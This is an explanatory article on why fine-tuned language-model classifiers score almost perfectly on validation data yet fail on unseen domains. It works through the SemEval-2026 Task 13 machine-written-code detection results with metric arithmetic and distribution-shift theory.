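# Why fine-tuned language models score near-perfectly on validation data and fail on unseen domains

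## What fine-tuning does and what a validation score measures

Fine-tuning is the standard way to turn a general language model into a classifier. A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and continues training it on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The resulting classifier often scores almost perfectly on validation data, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training, but does badly on text from a source that the training data lacked. In the master's thesis *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, Khamitov (2026) fine-tuned the model ModernBERT to tell machine-written code from human-written code. It scored 0.988 out of 1 on validation data and 0.243 on a sample that included programming languages and kinds of software absent from training.

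The 0.988 was a correct measurement, but of something narrower than most readers would assume.

### From pre-training to a classifier

Pre-training, the first stage, needs no human labels. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes the most common method for the type of network we discuss first. Some of the words in a sentence are hidden, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) to make the right words more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Predicting the hidden words well requires grammar, a grasp of the topic and a fair amount of general knowledge, so the parameters come to hold a representation of language that is useful for other tasks.

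A network of this type is an encoder. It takes a text x, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a list of numerical vectors, one per token. That output is not yet a decision about anything. To get one, the developer adds a small second network on top, the classification head, which typically takes a single vector as a summary of the whole text and turns it into a probability for each label:

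Pr(label given x) = Classify(Encode(x; θ); ω)

Here θ stands for the encoder's parameters and ω for the head's. The design goes back to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which showed that one added output layer was enough to set records on eleven language benchmarks of the time. It is still in use, for example in Khamitov's ModernBERT, which has 149 million parameters and a linear head.

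In end-to-end fine-tuning, the developer runs labelled examples through this combined model and adjusts both θ and ω to reduce the average loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. θ starts from its pre-trained values and changes in whatever way lowers the loss on these examples. The objective contains no description of what the labels mean and no term for text outside the dataset, so if an accidental feature of the data separates the classes, a model that uses that feature satisfies the objective.

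The alternative is to freeze θ and train only ω. The frozen encoder then produces vectors, usually called embeddings, and the classifier on top can be quite simple. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared the two approaches on two leading models of that period and found that the better one depended on how closely the new task resembled the pre-training task. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practicum for students, insists that researchers state which approach they used, because results with frozen embeddings do not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves. The phrase "embeddings plus a linear classifier" is not enough, because it can also describe a fine-tuned encoder. In one of Khamitov's pipelines, the encoder is fine-tuned, its head is removed, and its embeddings are passed to a separate classifier, so the task's training data has already changed the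 model that produces them.

Large generative models, which predict the next token of a text, can do the same job without a new head. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, put a code snippet into a prompt, asked whether a machine had generated it, and trained the model only on the answer token, "0" or "1". They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. These differences hardly matter for understanding a validation score, because both kinds of model take in text and produce a score for each label, using a mapping learned from labelled examples.

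### What a random split estimates

Developers normally divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters. They keep the validation set out of that process and use it to make choices, such as what learning rate to use or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. They should use the test set only once, at the end, to get the score they report in the paper.

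The easiest way to divide data is at random, which makes the parts resemble each other in every respect. One example is the data for SemEval-2026 Task 13, the competition on machine-written code that Berdichevsky and colleagues entered and that supplied Khamitov's data. The training set has 500,000 snippets, of which 238,475 are human-written. The validation set has 100,000, of which 47,695 are human-written, exactly one fifth of each training count. Both sets are 91.46% Python, 4.68% C++ and 3.86% Java. They were almost certainly split from one pool, so any regularity in that pool, relevant or accidental, appears in both.

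Some notation makes the consequence exact. Let P be the distribution behind the pool, so that P(x, y) is the probability of drawing text x with label y. The expected error of a classifier f is

err(f, P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from P

If the validation examples are independent draws from P and played no part in training, the share of them that f gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of err(f, P). The estimate is also very precise when there are many examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that the measured error on n examples differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 100,000 examples and an ε of one percentage point, this bound is about four in a billion. Choosing the best of k checkpoints on the same validation set makes the score slightly optimistic, but it multiplies the bound by at most k, which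 is rarely more than a few dozen.

So the validation score is a very trustworthy estimate of err(f, P). This is also why the usual check for overfitting finds no problem. An overfitted model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on fresh examples from the same source, so its training score is well above its validation score. Berdichevsky and colleagues looked for this gap, but their fine-tuned models scored essentially the same on both sets. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a validation loss that stayed close to the training loss across 120,000 steps, yet the system still lost 14.8 points between validation and test. The check compares two samples from P, so a model can pass it and still behave in any way on data from other sources.

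*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case from its authors' own experience. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood was easy to get from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormone levels and diet. Validating it on a random split of those samples would have shown the same near-perfect accuracy, even though the product would have been worthless.

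### When the data come from a different distribution

Let Q be the distribution of the data we want to use the model on. We need to know err(f, Q), but the calculation above does not include it. More validation data from P will not help, because it only makes the estimate of err(f, P) more precise.

In principle, a low error on P does not limit the error on Q. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same and every label is flipped. Then err(f, Q) = 1 − err(f, P), so a classifier that was right 99.4% of the time is wrong 99.4% of the time, and unlabelled inputs would not reveal the change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states the general rule that no meaningful prediction of the new labels is possible without some assumption about how the two distributions differ. Nobody expects a complete flip in practice, but the example shows that any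 reassurance about Q has to come from an assumption linking Q to P, which validation data drawn from P cannot test.

Learning theory does offer bounds on err(f, Q), with the assumption built into them. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives one for a model trained only on data from P. With high probability,

err(f, Q) ≤ err(best, Q) + S(n) + 2D + 2d

The first term is the error on Q of the best model in the class. S(n) is the error added by learning from a finite sample, and it shrinks as the number n of training examples grows. D is the average disagreement between the correct labels under P and under Q. The last term, d, is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of texts. It ranges from 0 to 1.

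More training data reduces only S(n), and d gets large quickly. If half of the texts in Q are of a kind that has probability zero under P, such as programs in languages missing from the training data, then d is at least 0.5 and the last term is at least 1. The bound is still true, but it allows an error of 100% and so rules nothing out. The bound is a worst case, and many models do well under large shifts, so a model's success on Q has to be measured.

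What observation turns up is uneven. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset called SNLI, and then tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model in their study, with 30 billion parameters, got 96.1% right on SNLI itself. On MNLI it got 86.0%. On PAWS it got 49.7%, where guessing would get 50%. One classifier, one in-distribution score, and two choices of Q with opposite verdicts. (The training sets were tiny, 128 examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to fine-tuning at full scale.)

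Q can differ from P in several ways. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes two ways to factor a joint distribution P(x, y), as P(x)·P(y given x) or as P(y)·P(x given y). Each of the three classic kinds of shift changes one factor. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds a fourth kind, in which the data are a mixture of groups whose weights change.

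| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | A case in code detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | P(y given x) | Programs in Go, after training on Python, C++ and Java |
| Label shift | The class shares, P(y) | P(x given y) | Machine-written code falls from half of the data to a fifth |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and label, P(y given x) | Often P(x) | An employer starts to count human code that an assistant tidied up as machine-written |
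| Sub-population shift | The weights of the groups | The distribution within each group | Python falls from 91% of the data to a third |

An unseen domain is a group with weight zero in P and more than zero in Q. This makes it much harder to handle than the other cases. The textbook correction for covariate shift weights each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that kinds of text more common in Q than in P count for more, but where P(x) is zero there is no example to weight. A model can fail under covariate shift even though the right answer for every input stays the same, because training only required it to agree with the rule behind those answers on texts from P, and a shortcut can do that.

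Real shifts rarely fit a single category in the table. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* notes the criticism that neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift is adequate for common tasks. Task 13 has both. Its test data includes new programming languages and new kinds of software, and 77.7% of the snippets in its labelled test sample are human-written, compared with 47.7% in training.

### Reading one confusion matrix

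The error rate treats all mistakes alike. Most papers on this subject report scores that separate them, and one real table is enough to define the lot. Berdichevsky and colleagues ran their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a generative model with 32 billion parameters, on the 100,000 validation snippets of Task 13:

| | Model's label: human | Model's label: machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (47,695) | 47,496 | 199 |
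| Machine-written (52,305) | 402 | 51,903 |

The positive class here is "machine", the one the detector is looking for. Precision is the share of flagged snippets that are machine-written, 51,903 out of 52,102, or 0.996. Recall is the share of machine-written snippets that the model flags, 51,903 out of 52,305, or 0.992. The false positive rate is the share of human-written snippets that the model flags, 199 out of 47,695, or 0.42%. If the snippets were student assignments, the false positive rate would be the chance of falsely accusing a student who wrote their own work.

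F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, while a plain average would give 0.5. For the machine class here, F1 is 0.9942. With "human" as the positive class, precision is 0.992, recall is 0.996 and F1 is 0.9937. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.994, and it gives both classes equal weight however many examples each has.

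Macro-F1 has no fixed chance level. On Khamitov's test sample of 1,000 snippets, about 777 of them human-written, labeling each one by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.46. ModernBERT scored 0.243, well below that.

All of these numbers depend on a decision threshold. The model gives each snippet a score between 0 and 1 for "machine", and someone has to choose how high that score must be for the snippet to be flagged. The default is 0.5, which is equivalent to picking the more probable of two labels, as Berdichevsky and colleagues did. Raising the threshold can only lower the false positive rate and recall or leave them unchanged. When the two classes are as far apart as in this table, the exact threshold makes little difference, which is one reason people keep the default and then use it on data where the choice matters a great deal.

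The table also shows that a different mix of familiar languages or generators in the test set could not explain most of the later drop in score. Qwen3-32B got 0.51% of the Python snippets wrong, 1.52% of the C++ and 1.76% of the Java. Its overall error was 0.60% because nine-tenths of the snippets were Python. With equal thirds it would be 1.26%, and with only Java 1.76%. Error varied more by the model that wrote the code, but the highest rate, for one of IBM's Granite models, was still only 4.11%. The same detector scored 0.760 on the competition's test set, so most of the loss must come from material that the validation set did not contain.

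### Why shared tasks expose the gap

Researchers who build a detector usually also build its test from the data at hand, so the test can end up close to the training distribution without any bad faith. Khamitov's review of earlier work describes GPTSniffer, a fine-tuned encoder that identified machine-written code with over 95% accuracy on Java programs from GitHub, with ChatGPT as the only generator. That result doesn't measure how well it would work on another language or generator.

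A shared task is a public competition in which every team trains on the same data, and the organisers choose Q and score every team on the same hidden test set. SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, is a long-running series of shared tasks, and its *First Call for Task Proposals* for 2026 describes the common ground as shared datasets and standardised metrics. According to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisers release the evaluation data at the start of a fixed period, and teams must return their systems' outputs before it ends. Teams already have the training data and know the metric when this period starts.

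The SemEval organisers made Task 13 difficult on purpose, and announced in the call for participation that the test set would have strong out-of-distribution shifts. Teams could train only on the official data, which covered three programming languages and consisted of solutions to algorithmic problems. The test set added five languages, plus research and production code. Its 500,000 snippets are unlabelled, so teams that submit predictions get back a score but no list of mistakes. The organisers did publish labels for 1,000 of the test snippets, and Khamitov's 0.243 comes from those.

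## Measuring the gap in a shared task on machine-written code

In Subtask A of SemEval-2026 Task 13, systems label each code snippet as human-written or machine-written and are ranked by macro-F1. According to the call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Workshop Task 13* (Nakov, 2025), the organisers wanted to find out, for example, whether a system that learned from competitive-programming solutions can recognise machine-written code in GitHub repositories. The validation set contains only competitive-programming solutions, so a validation score can't show this, and the competition measures the drop from validation to test.

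### The data and the four settings

The task draws heavily on DroidCollection, a public set of more than a million code samples from 43 code-writing models and three domains. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) built the collection in *Droid* and used it to show that existing detectors did not generalise to programming languages and domains outside their training data. The organisers deliberately kept the training data for Subtask A narrow. Nine-tenths of the snippets are in Python, and all of them solve algorithmic problems.

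The five languages that appear only in the test set are Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, and the new domains are research and production code. Crossing familiar and new languages with familiar and new domains gives four settings, which Khamitov lists from the organisers' description:

| | Algorithmic code | Research and production code |
|---|---|---|
| Python, C++ and Java | Seen language, seen domain | Seen language, unseen domain |
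| The five new languages | Unseen language, seen domain | Unseen language, unseen domain |

Only algorithmic code in C++, Python and Java resembles the validation set. Its share of the test set is an estimate, because the full test set has no labels and teams had to guess each snippet's language with their own detectors. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* estimates that 28.3% of the test set is algorithmic Python and 1.7% is algorithmic C++. JavaScript makes up 13.3%, Java 12.0%, C# and PHP 5.4% each, and Go 0.5%. The remaining 33.4% is "unknown". By that estimate, perhaps a third of the test set resembles the data the models learned from.

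The test snippets are also longer, averaging 1,421 characters against 837 in training (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026, *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). This matters for an encoder that reads at most 512 tokens of each file.

Teams could train only on the official data, so they could not fix the mismatch by collecting more. They could start from any pre-trained model except those already fine-tuned to detect machine-written code. All the teams therefore faced the same mismatch with the same 500,000 examples, and the differences between their scores come from the model they started with and what they did with those examples.

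### Validation and test scores side by side

Several teams published scores that can be compared with Khamitov's. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained standard classifiers on embeddings from pre-trained code models. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT, an encoder pre-trained on source code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose generative model, and also reported the score of the organisers' CodeBERT baseline.

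In the table, "sample" means the 1,000 test snippets with published labels, and "full" means the 500,000 snippets that Kaggle, the competition platform, scored. A dash means the named source gives no comparable validation score for that system. GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5+ are also models pre-trained on code.

| System | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' CodeBERT baseline (from Skurla and colleagues) | – | 0.305 | Full |
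| Khamitov: CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.403 | Sample |
| Khamitov: ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.243 | Sample |
| Khamitov: UniXcoder, fine-tuned, then a separate classifier on its embeddings | 0.984 | 0.516 | Sample |
| Yotkova and colleagues: GraphCodeBERT embeddings | 0.982 | 0.251 | Sample |
| Yotkova and colleagues: CodeT5+ embeddings | 0.975 | 0.494 | Sample |
| Team Duo: CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.994 (F1 on training data) | 0.353 (F1 for one class) | Sample |
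| Skurla and colleagues: Gemma-3-27B, fine-tuned | – | 0.698 | Full |
| Ispas and Nisioi: CodeBERT, fine-tuned | – | 0.737 | Full |
| Ispas and Nisioi: character counts and logistic regression | – | 0.266 | Full |
| UCSC-NLP: UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.845 | Unclear |

For systems with both validation and test macro-F1 scores, the drop ranges from 0.15 to 0.75. Berdichevsky and colleagues' Qwen3-32B detector fell from 0.994 to 0.760, a drop towards the low end of that range. Ispas and Nisioi came 6th of 81 with a test score of 0.737, and Skurla and colleagues came 10th with 0.698, so a test score around 0.7 was a strong result.

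CodeBERT appears in four rows, and its macro-F1 on test data ranges from about 0.3 to 0.737, even though the pre-trained weights were the same each time and the examples came from the same official pool. ModernBERT's results also vary. It scored lowest of all the methods Khamitov tried, but Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that a fine-tuned ModernBERT beat encoders pre-trained specifically for code. A CodeBERT score of 0.4 on Task 13 therefore applies only to one training run and one way of scoring it. Most of the variation probably comes from the training recipe, but some comes from the scoring.

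A detector with a small gap can also be a poor one. Yotkova and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on three simple ratios, such as the share of lines that are comments. It scored 0.648 on validation data and 0.639 on test data, a gap of only 0.009. Its test score is higher than that of every fine-tuned classifier in Khamitov's rows, but still 0.1 below the best CodeBERT. The gap is useful for judging how far to distrust a validation score, but the test score is the better basis for choosing a detector.

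### Making the figures comparable

The test column mixes scores from two test sets, a sample and the full test. Khamitov scored five systems on both, and the full-test score was lower every time. The difference was about 0.01 for the UniXcoder system and for one that splits long files into overlapping chunks, 0.02 for a CodeT5+ system, and 0.03 for a classifier that uses only comments. It was 0.08 for a classifier that uses features of the code's syntax tree and a tuned threshold (0.549 on the sample, 0.467 on the full test).

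Part of this is noise. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound for 1,000 examples than for the 100,000 in the validation set. It guarantees only that measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of true accuracy 95% of the time. Macro-F1 on the sample is probably noisier, since half of it depends on the 223 machine-written snippets. So a difference of 0.03 between two systems on the sample is weak evidence that one is better.

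The rest of the gap probably comes from teams using the sample's labels to choose settings. The settings that score best on those 1,000 snippets will score a little worse on the other 499,000. Khamitov suspects this happened with the systems that combine syntax-tree features with embeddings, which sometimes improved on the sample but got worse on Kaggle. Skurla and colleagues went further and used the sample to decide which checkpoint to keep, with the organisers' permission. For their system, only the full-test score counts as a test result, because a score on the sample would be a validation score.

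Even a full-test score can be the best of several. Skurla and colleagues list full-test scores for thirteen variants, covering eight models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, some of them with two thresholds. The best score is the 0.698 in the table, and the median is 0.564. Because the scores are computed on 500,000 snippets, choosing the best of thirteen introduces almost no statistical bias, so 0.698 is a fair estimate for that variant. It is a poor guide to what another team will get on its first attempt at the same approach.

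Yotkova and colleagues describe extracting embeddings and mention no fine-tuning of the encoders, so their 0.251 for GraphCodeBERT most likely comes from a frozen model. Ispas and Nisioi fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT and scored 0.730 on the full test. Because the methods differ, neither score can substitute for the other. If the encoder was frozen, the fall from 0.982 to 0.251 means that fine-tuning is not required to produce the gap. A simple classifier on fixed embeddings can also rely on an accidental feature of the training pool.

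Team Duo's 0.353 is the F1 of the machine class alone, so it has to be converted to macro-F1 before it can be compared with the other scores. It comes from a precision of 0.2210 and a recall of 0.8789. That recall equals 196/223 to four decimal places, and the labelled sample contains 223 machine-written snippets, so the team almost certainly scored its detector on that sample. The precision and recall then determine the whole confusion matrix, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.273. This is 0.13 below Khamitov's CodeBERT, whereas the published scores differ by only 0.05.

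The same kind of arithmetic raises doubts about the highest score in the table. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* gives precision and recall for both classes, and together they determine what share h of the test data was human-written. Human recall is 0.760 and human precision is 0.920, so the system labelled 0.760h / 0.920 = 0.826h of the data as human, of which 0.066h was really machine-written. Machine recall is 0.938, so the system missed 0.062(1 − h) of the machine-written snippets. These are the same snippets, and setting the two expressions equal gives

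h = 0.062 / (0.066 + 0.062) ≈ 0.48

The labelled sample is 77.7% human. With these recalls, a test set that is 48% human would also give an accuracy of 0.85, but the reported accuracy is 0.892. No team could have computed per-class figures on the full test, because the organisers did not release its labels. It is therefore unclear which data the 0.845 refers to, and neither it nor the accuracy is a safe basis for conclusions. If the two recalls are right and the detector kept them on data with 77.7% human code, its macro-F1 would be about 0.77. That is still a very good score, close to that of Berdichevsky and colleagues.

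### What a system can score without reading the code

Suppose a system answers "human" every time. Its recall for the human class is 1 and its precision is p, the human share of the test data, so the F1 for that class is 2p/(1 + p). For the machine class the F1 is 0, because the system finds none of its members. Averaging the two gives

macro-F1 = p / (1 + p)

On the labelled sample, p is 0.777 and the formula gives 0.437. Answering "machine" every time gives 0.182, using 0.223 for p.

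A system could also guess at random. If it answers "machine" with probability r whatever the snippet contains, and q = 1 − p is the machine share, then

macro-F1 = qr/(q + r) + p(1 − r)/(p + 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, this is 0.458 on the sample. The best choice is r = q, which means guessing "machine" as often as machine-written code occurs. Each class then has an F1 equal to its share, and the average is 0.5. The same holds for any class mix, so 0.5 is the highest expected score on a large test set for a system that ignores the code. Skurla and colleagues list 0.50 as their random baseline, which is correct for guesses weighted by the true class shares, but a fair coin would score about 0.46 on this test.

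Khamitov's fine-tuned CodeBERT (0.403) and ModernBERT (0.243), Team Duo's CodeBERT, and the GraphCodeBERT embeddings all score below the system that answers "human" to everything, although they got about 99% right on familiar data. The gap is wider in accuracy, where Khamitov's CodeBERT scores 0.412 and the constant answer scores 0.777.

Nobody outside the organisers knows the exact human share, p, of the full test set. If the labelled sample is a random draw from it, p is between 75% and 80%, and always answering "human" would score between 0.43 and 0.45. The organisers' baseline, at 0.305, and the character-count model of Ispas and Nisioi, at 0.266, both score well below that. Yotkova and colleagues submitted an all-"human" answer to Kaggle as a sanity check. They then gained 0.05 by adding a single rule that flagged a snippet as machine-written if the name of a programming language stood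 alone on a line before the code. Only about 1% of training snippets contain that pattern. If the all-"human" answer scored 0.44, the rule would raise it to about 0.49, higher than the organisers' baseline and most of the models that scored near-perfectly on validation data.

The organisers made the same comparison in *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a closely related benchmark. They trained detectors on 500,000 snippets in Python, Java and C++ and tested them on a million snippets covering the same four settings. They report 0.438 for always choosing the majority class and 0.457 for random guessing, which fits a test set that is 78% human. The six encoders they fine-tuned scored between 0.255 and 0.341. Their best trained system, a support vector machine used as a simple linear classifier on word counts, scored 0.431, just below the majority-class score. Six other classical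 systems each scored 0.180, the score for answering "machine" every time.

A trained model can do worse than random guessing when most of its errors go in one direction. On a test set where most code is human-written, a detector that labels most unfamiliar code "machine" falls from 0.46, the score for random guessing, towards 0.18. Khamitov's ModernBERT scores closer to 0.18 than to 0.46.

### New domains against new languages

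The four settings allow a finer question, namely which kind of novelty does the damage. Orel and colleagues averaged macro-F1 over their detectors in each setting. The table gives the mean, with the standard deviation across detectors in brackets:

| | Languages in the training data | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic code | 0.63 (0.30) | 0.42 (0.12) |
| New domains | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.07) |

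A new language lowers the average detector's score by about 0.2. A new domain lowers it by about 0.4, whether or not the language is also new. So a detector trained on Python contest solutions does worse on Python from a research project than on a contest solution in Go. Orel and colleagues attribute this to different coding conventions. Research code often has long explanatory comments, while contest solutions are short and have few comments.

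The mean of 0.63 on familiar data is far below the near-perfect validation scores in the earlier table, and its large standard deviation suggests a mixture of good detectors and degenerate ones. Each setting's score also depends on its mix of human and machine code, which Orel and colleagues do not report. If human code is more common in research and production than in contest data, a detector that over-flags would score lower there for that reason alone. I still expect the ordering to hold, because 0.20 is so close to the score for always answering "machine" that it shows little ability to detect machine code.

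On Task 13's labelled snippets, Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT got 14% wrong in C++ and Java, 19% in C and 20% in JavaScript, while their CodeT5+ got 38% wrong in JavaScript. CodeBERT's error rate rises only modestly in a new language, which agrees with the smaller of the two effects in *AICD Bench*, though the team had trained specifically for unseen languages. Only a hundred or so of the thousand snippets can be in JavaScript, so CodeBERT's six-point difference could easily be chance, but CodeT5+'s 38% is harder to explain that way.

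### Whether the test is fair

A competitor who scored 0.25 could object that the test is unreasonable, and that the low score reflects a messy test set more than a poor detector. The training data consist of contest solutions in three languages, and the rules forbade adding any other data. Much of the test data is barely code. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes the 33.4% of test data in an unknown language as snippets that mix code and text, which were entirely absent from training. Yotkova and colleagues found lines such as "it's 4am i've been there?" and runs of repeated characters in the test snippets.

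Some of the facts behind the objection are doubtful. The UCSC-NLP breakdown has no row for C, one of the eight test languages, so part of the "unknown" third may be ordinary C that a language detector failed to identify. The training data are also less clean than assumed in the objection. Yotkova and colleagues used a classifier to separate lines of text from lines of code and found text-like lines in both machine-written and human-written training snippets. In snippets with any such lines, text-like lines averaged 17% of the total for machine-written code and 7% for human-written code. The classifier makes mistakes, but a model trained on this data had probably seen some mixture of code and prose.

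Even if no detector trained on the official data could classify the mixed third of the test, that would explain only part of the gap. Assuming that third has the same class balance as the rest, a detector that is right on every snippet outside it would have a macro-F1 of 0.88 if it labeled the whole third "human" and 0.72 if it labeled it all "machine". If it were wrong on every mixed snippet, it would still score 0.61. The fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.25 to 0.40, so they must also be failing on many ordinary snippets.

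Other results show that the test contains a usable signal. Yotkova and colleagues scored 0.656 on the full test with a decision tree only two levels deep, which used the share of comment lines and the share of verbs within comments. In *AICD Bench*, Orel and colleagues gave a 5% sample of the test data to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025 with no training on the task, and asked it to reason before answering. It scored 0.623, well above all the detectors they had trained on half a million examples. They also read human-written snippets that all their models had labelled machine-written. They found no consistent traits of machine writing and concluded that the snippets were genuine human code that fell outside the patterns seen in training. This is evidence against wrong labels causing the failures, at least in the sister benchmark.

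The organisers say they designed the mismatch deliberately. Orel and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations gave optimistic results because they changed the language, the domain or the generator one at a time, whereas in real use all three change together. I find this a persuasive reason for a hard test. A teacher or an employer who runs a detector has no control over what people submit, so a detector that works only on clean contest solutions in Python is not much use to them.

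The objection does hold against using the score to predict performance on other code. The organisers chose the proportions of the test set, including the share of human code and the amount of mixed content, and another choice would have given the same models different scores. A macro-F1 of 0.74 on Task 13 estimates performance on the organisers' mixture. The same detector might do far better for a company that screens only algorithmic Python exercises, and worse for one that screens research code.

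## Splitting the drop into precision and recall, and moving the threshold

A detector can score lower on new data because it flags too much human work or because it misses too much machine output. Macro-F1 falls either way, but the first error can accuse an honest student, while the second lets a dishonest one through. The repair also differs, since a new decision threshold sometimes recovers much of the loss and sometimes no threshold helps. Precision and recall separate these cases, but both are easy to misread. Precision depends on the class mix of the test data as well as on the detector, and a detector can get high recall just by flagging a lot.

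### What precision depends on

Let π be the positive share, meaning the proportion of the data that is machine-written. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a fraction πr of all the data and wrongly flags a fraction (1−π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

The same identity is easier to reason with as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [r / f]

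The odds that a flagged snippet is machine-written equal the odds that a random snippet is machine-written, multiplied by r/f. The detector affects precision only through this ratio. If r equals f, precision equals π, so a flag carries no information. For example, a system that flags 90% of all snippets at random has a recall of 0.9, but its f is also 0.9.

### A recall of 0.88 with no detection behind it

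Team Duo's fine-tuned CodeBERT is close to that extreme. Subhiksha G and colleagues report a test recall of 0.8789 and a precision of 0.2210 for the machine class, and, as the previous section worked out, these figures fit the 1,000 labelled test snippets, of which 22.3% are machine-written. With π = 0.223, the identity gives the false positive rate:

f = r × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] = 0.8789 × 0.287 × 3.525 ≈ 0.889

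In counts, the detector did this:

| | Flagged as machine | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (777) | 691 | 86 |
| Machine-written (223) | 196 | 27 |

The detector flagged 887 of the 1,000 snippets and caught 196 of the machine-written ones. Picking 887 snippets at random would catch 198 on average, so the detector's high recall comes from flagging almost everything.

This depends on π, the machine-written share of the snippets, which could differ from 22.3%. The two published figures rule out a share above 24.4%, because f cannot exceed 1. Between 22.1% and 24.4%, the detector does no better than chance, and below 22.1% it has some ability. If only 15% of the snippets were machine-written, f would be 0.55, which is still very poor but clearly lower than the recall. The match with the labelled sample makes 22.3% by far the most likely figure.

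Subhiksha G and colleagues also interpret the result as over-prediction of machine-generated code. They blame domain mismatch, unfamiliar syntax and insufficient training, and they recommend training for more epochs (passes through the training data). That recommendation seems inconsistent with an F1 of 0.9935 on the training data, which leaves a model very little to learn from more epochs.

Khamitov's fine-tuned CodeBERT looks better, with a macro-F1 of 0.403 on the same labelled sample. Khamitov does not report its recall, but only one pair of counts fits both the macro-F1 and the reported accuracy of 0.412. The model flagged about 145 of the 223 machine-written snippets and about 510 of the 777 human-written ones, a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 66%. Flagging the same share of the sample at random would give an expected macro-F1 of 0.405.

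So both fine-tuned CodeBERTs separate the classes no better than chance at the threshold their developers used. The 0.13 difference between their macro-F1 scores comes entirely from how often each model flags, so the published scores can't be used to tell which training recipe separates the classes better.

### What the change in class shares costs

Machine-written code makes up 52.3% of the training data but 22.3% of the labelled sample. Khamitov attributes the low precision and the poor fit of the default threshold to this change in label distribution.

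Suppose a detector has r = 0.99 and f = 0.01, and neither changes on the new data. By the identity, moving π from 0.523 to 0.223 lowers precision from 0.991 to 0.966 and macro-F1 from 0.990 to 0.986. For label shift alone to lower this detector's precision to Team Duo's 0.221, machine-written code would have to make up about 0.3% of the test.

By the odds form, cutting the share of positives from 52.3% to 22.3% divides the odds that a flag is right by 3.8 for any detector. Precision barely changes here because those odds start above 100 to 1. But for a detector with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the same label shift lowers precision from 0.77 to 0.46. On Task 13, then, the new domains and languages do the most damage by raising f, and the class mix lowers precision further.

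Outside competitions the class mix can matter more. If 1% of the submissions to a course are machine-written, half the submissions flagged by the detector with r = 0.99 and f = 0.01 are human-written, even though r and f have not changed since validation.

### When detectors miss machine text instead

Detectors can also fail by missing machine-generated text. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov et al., 2023) built a large collection of human-written and machine-generated prose, trained detectors on the output of one text generator at a time, and tested each on text from other generators in the same domain. Text from BLOOMz, an open model tuned mainly on language-processing tasks, stood out. Detectors trained on other generators missed much of it, and detectors trained on BLOOMz missed much of the text from the other generators.

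The starkest case is ELECTRA, a pre-trained encoder that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on abstracts from the paper repository arXiv, some human-written and some from BLOOMz. They report precision and recall on test sets that are half human and half machine, which is enough to work out f:

| Generator of the machine text | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz (seen in training) | 97.0% | 2.0% |
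| Cohere | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| ChatGPT | 2.6% | 2.8% |

On ChatGPT abstracts, r and f are practically equal, as they are for Team Duo's detector, but this model labels nearly everything as human. A user who checked only how often it labeled human writing as machine-generated would think it was very good.

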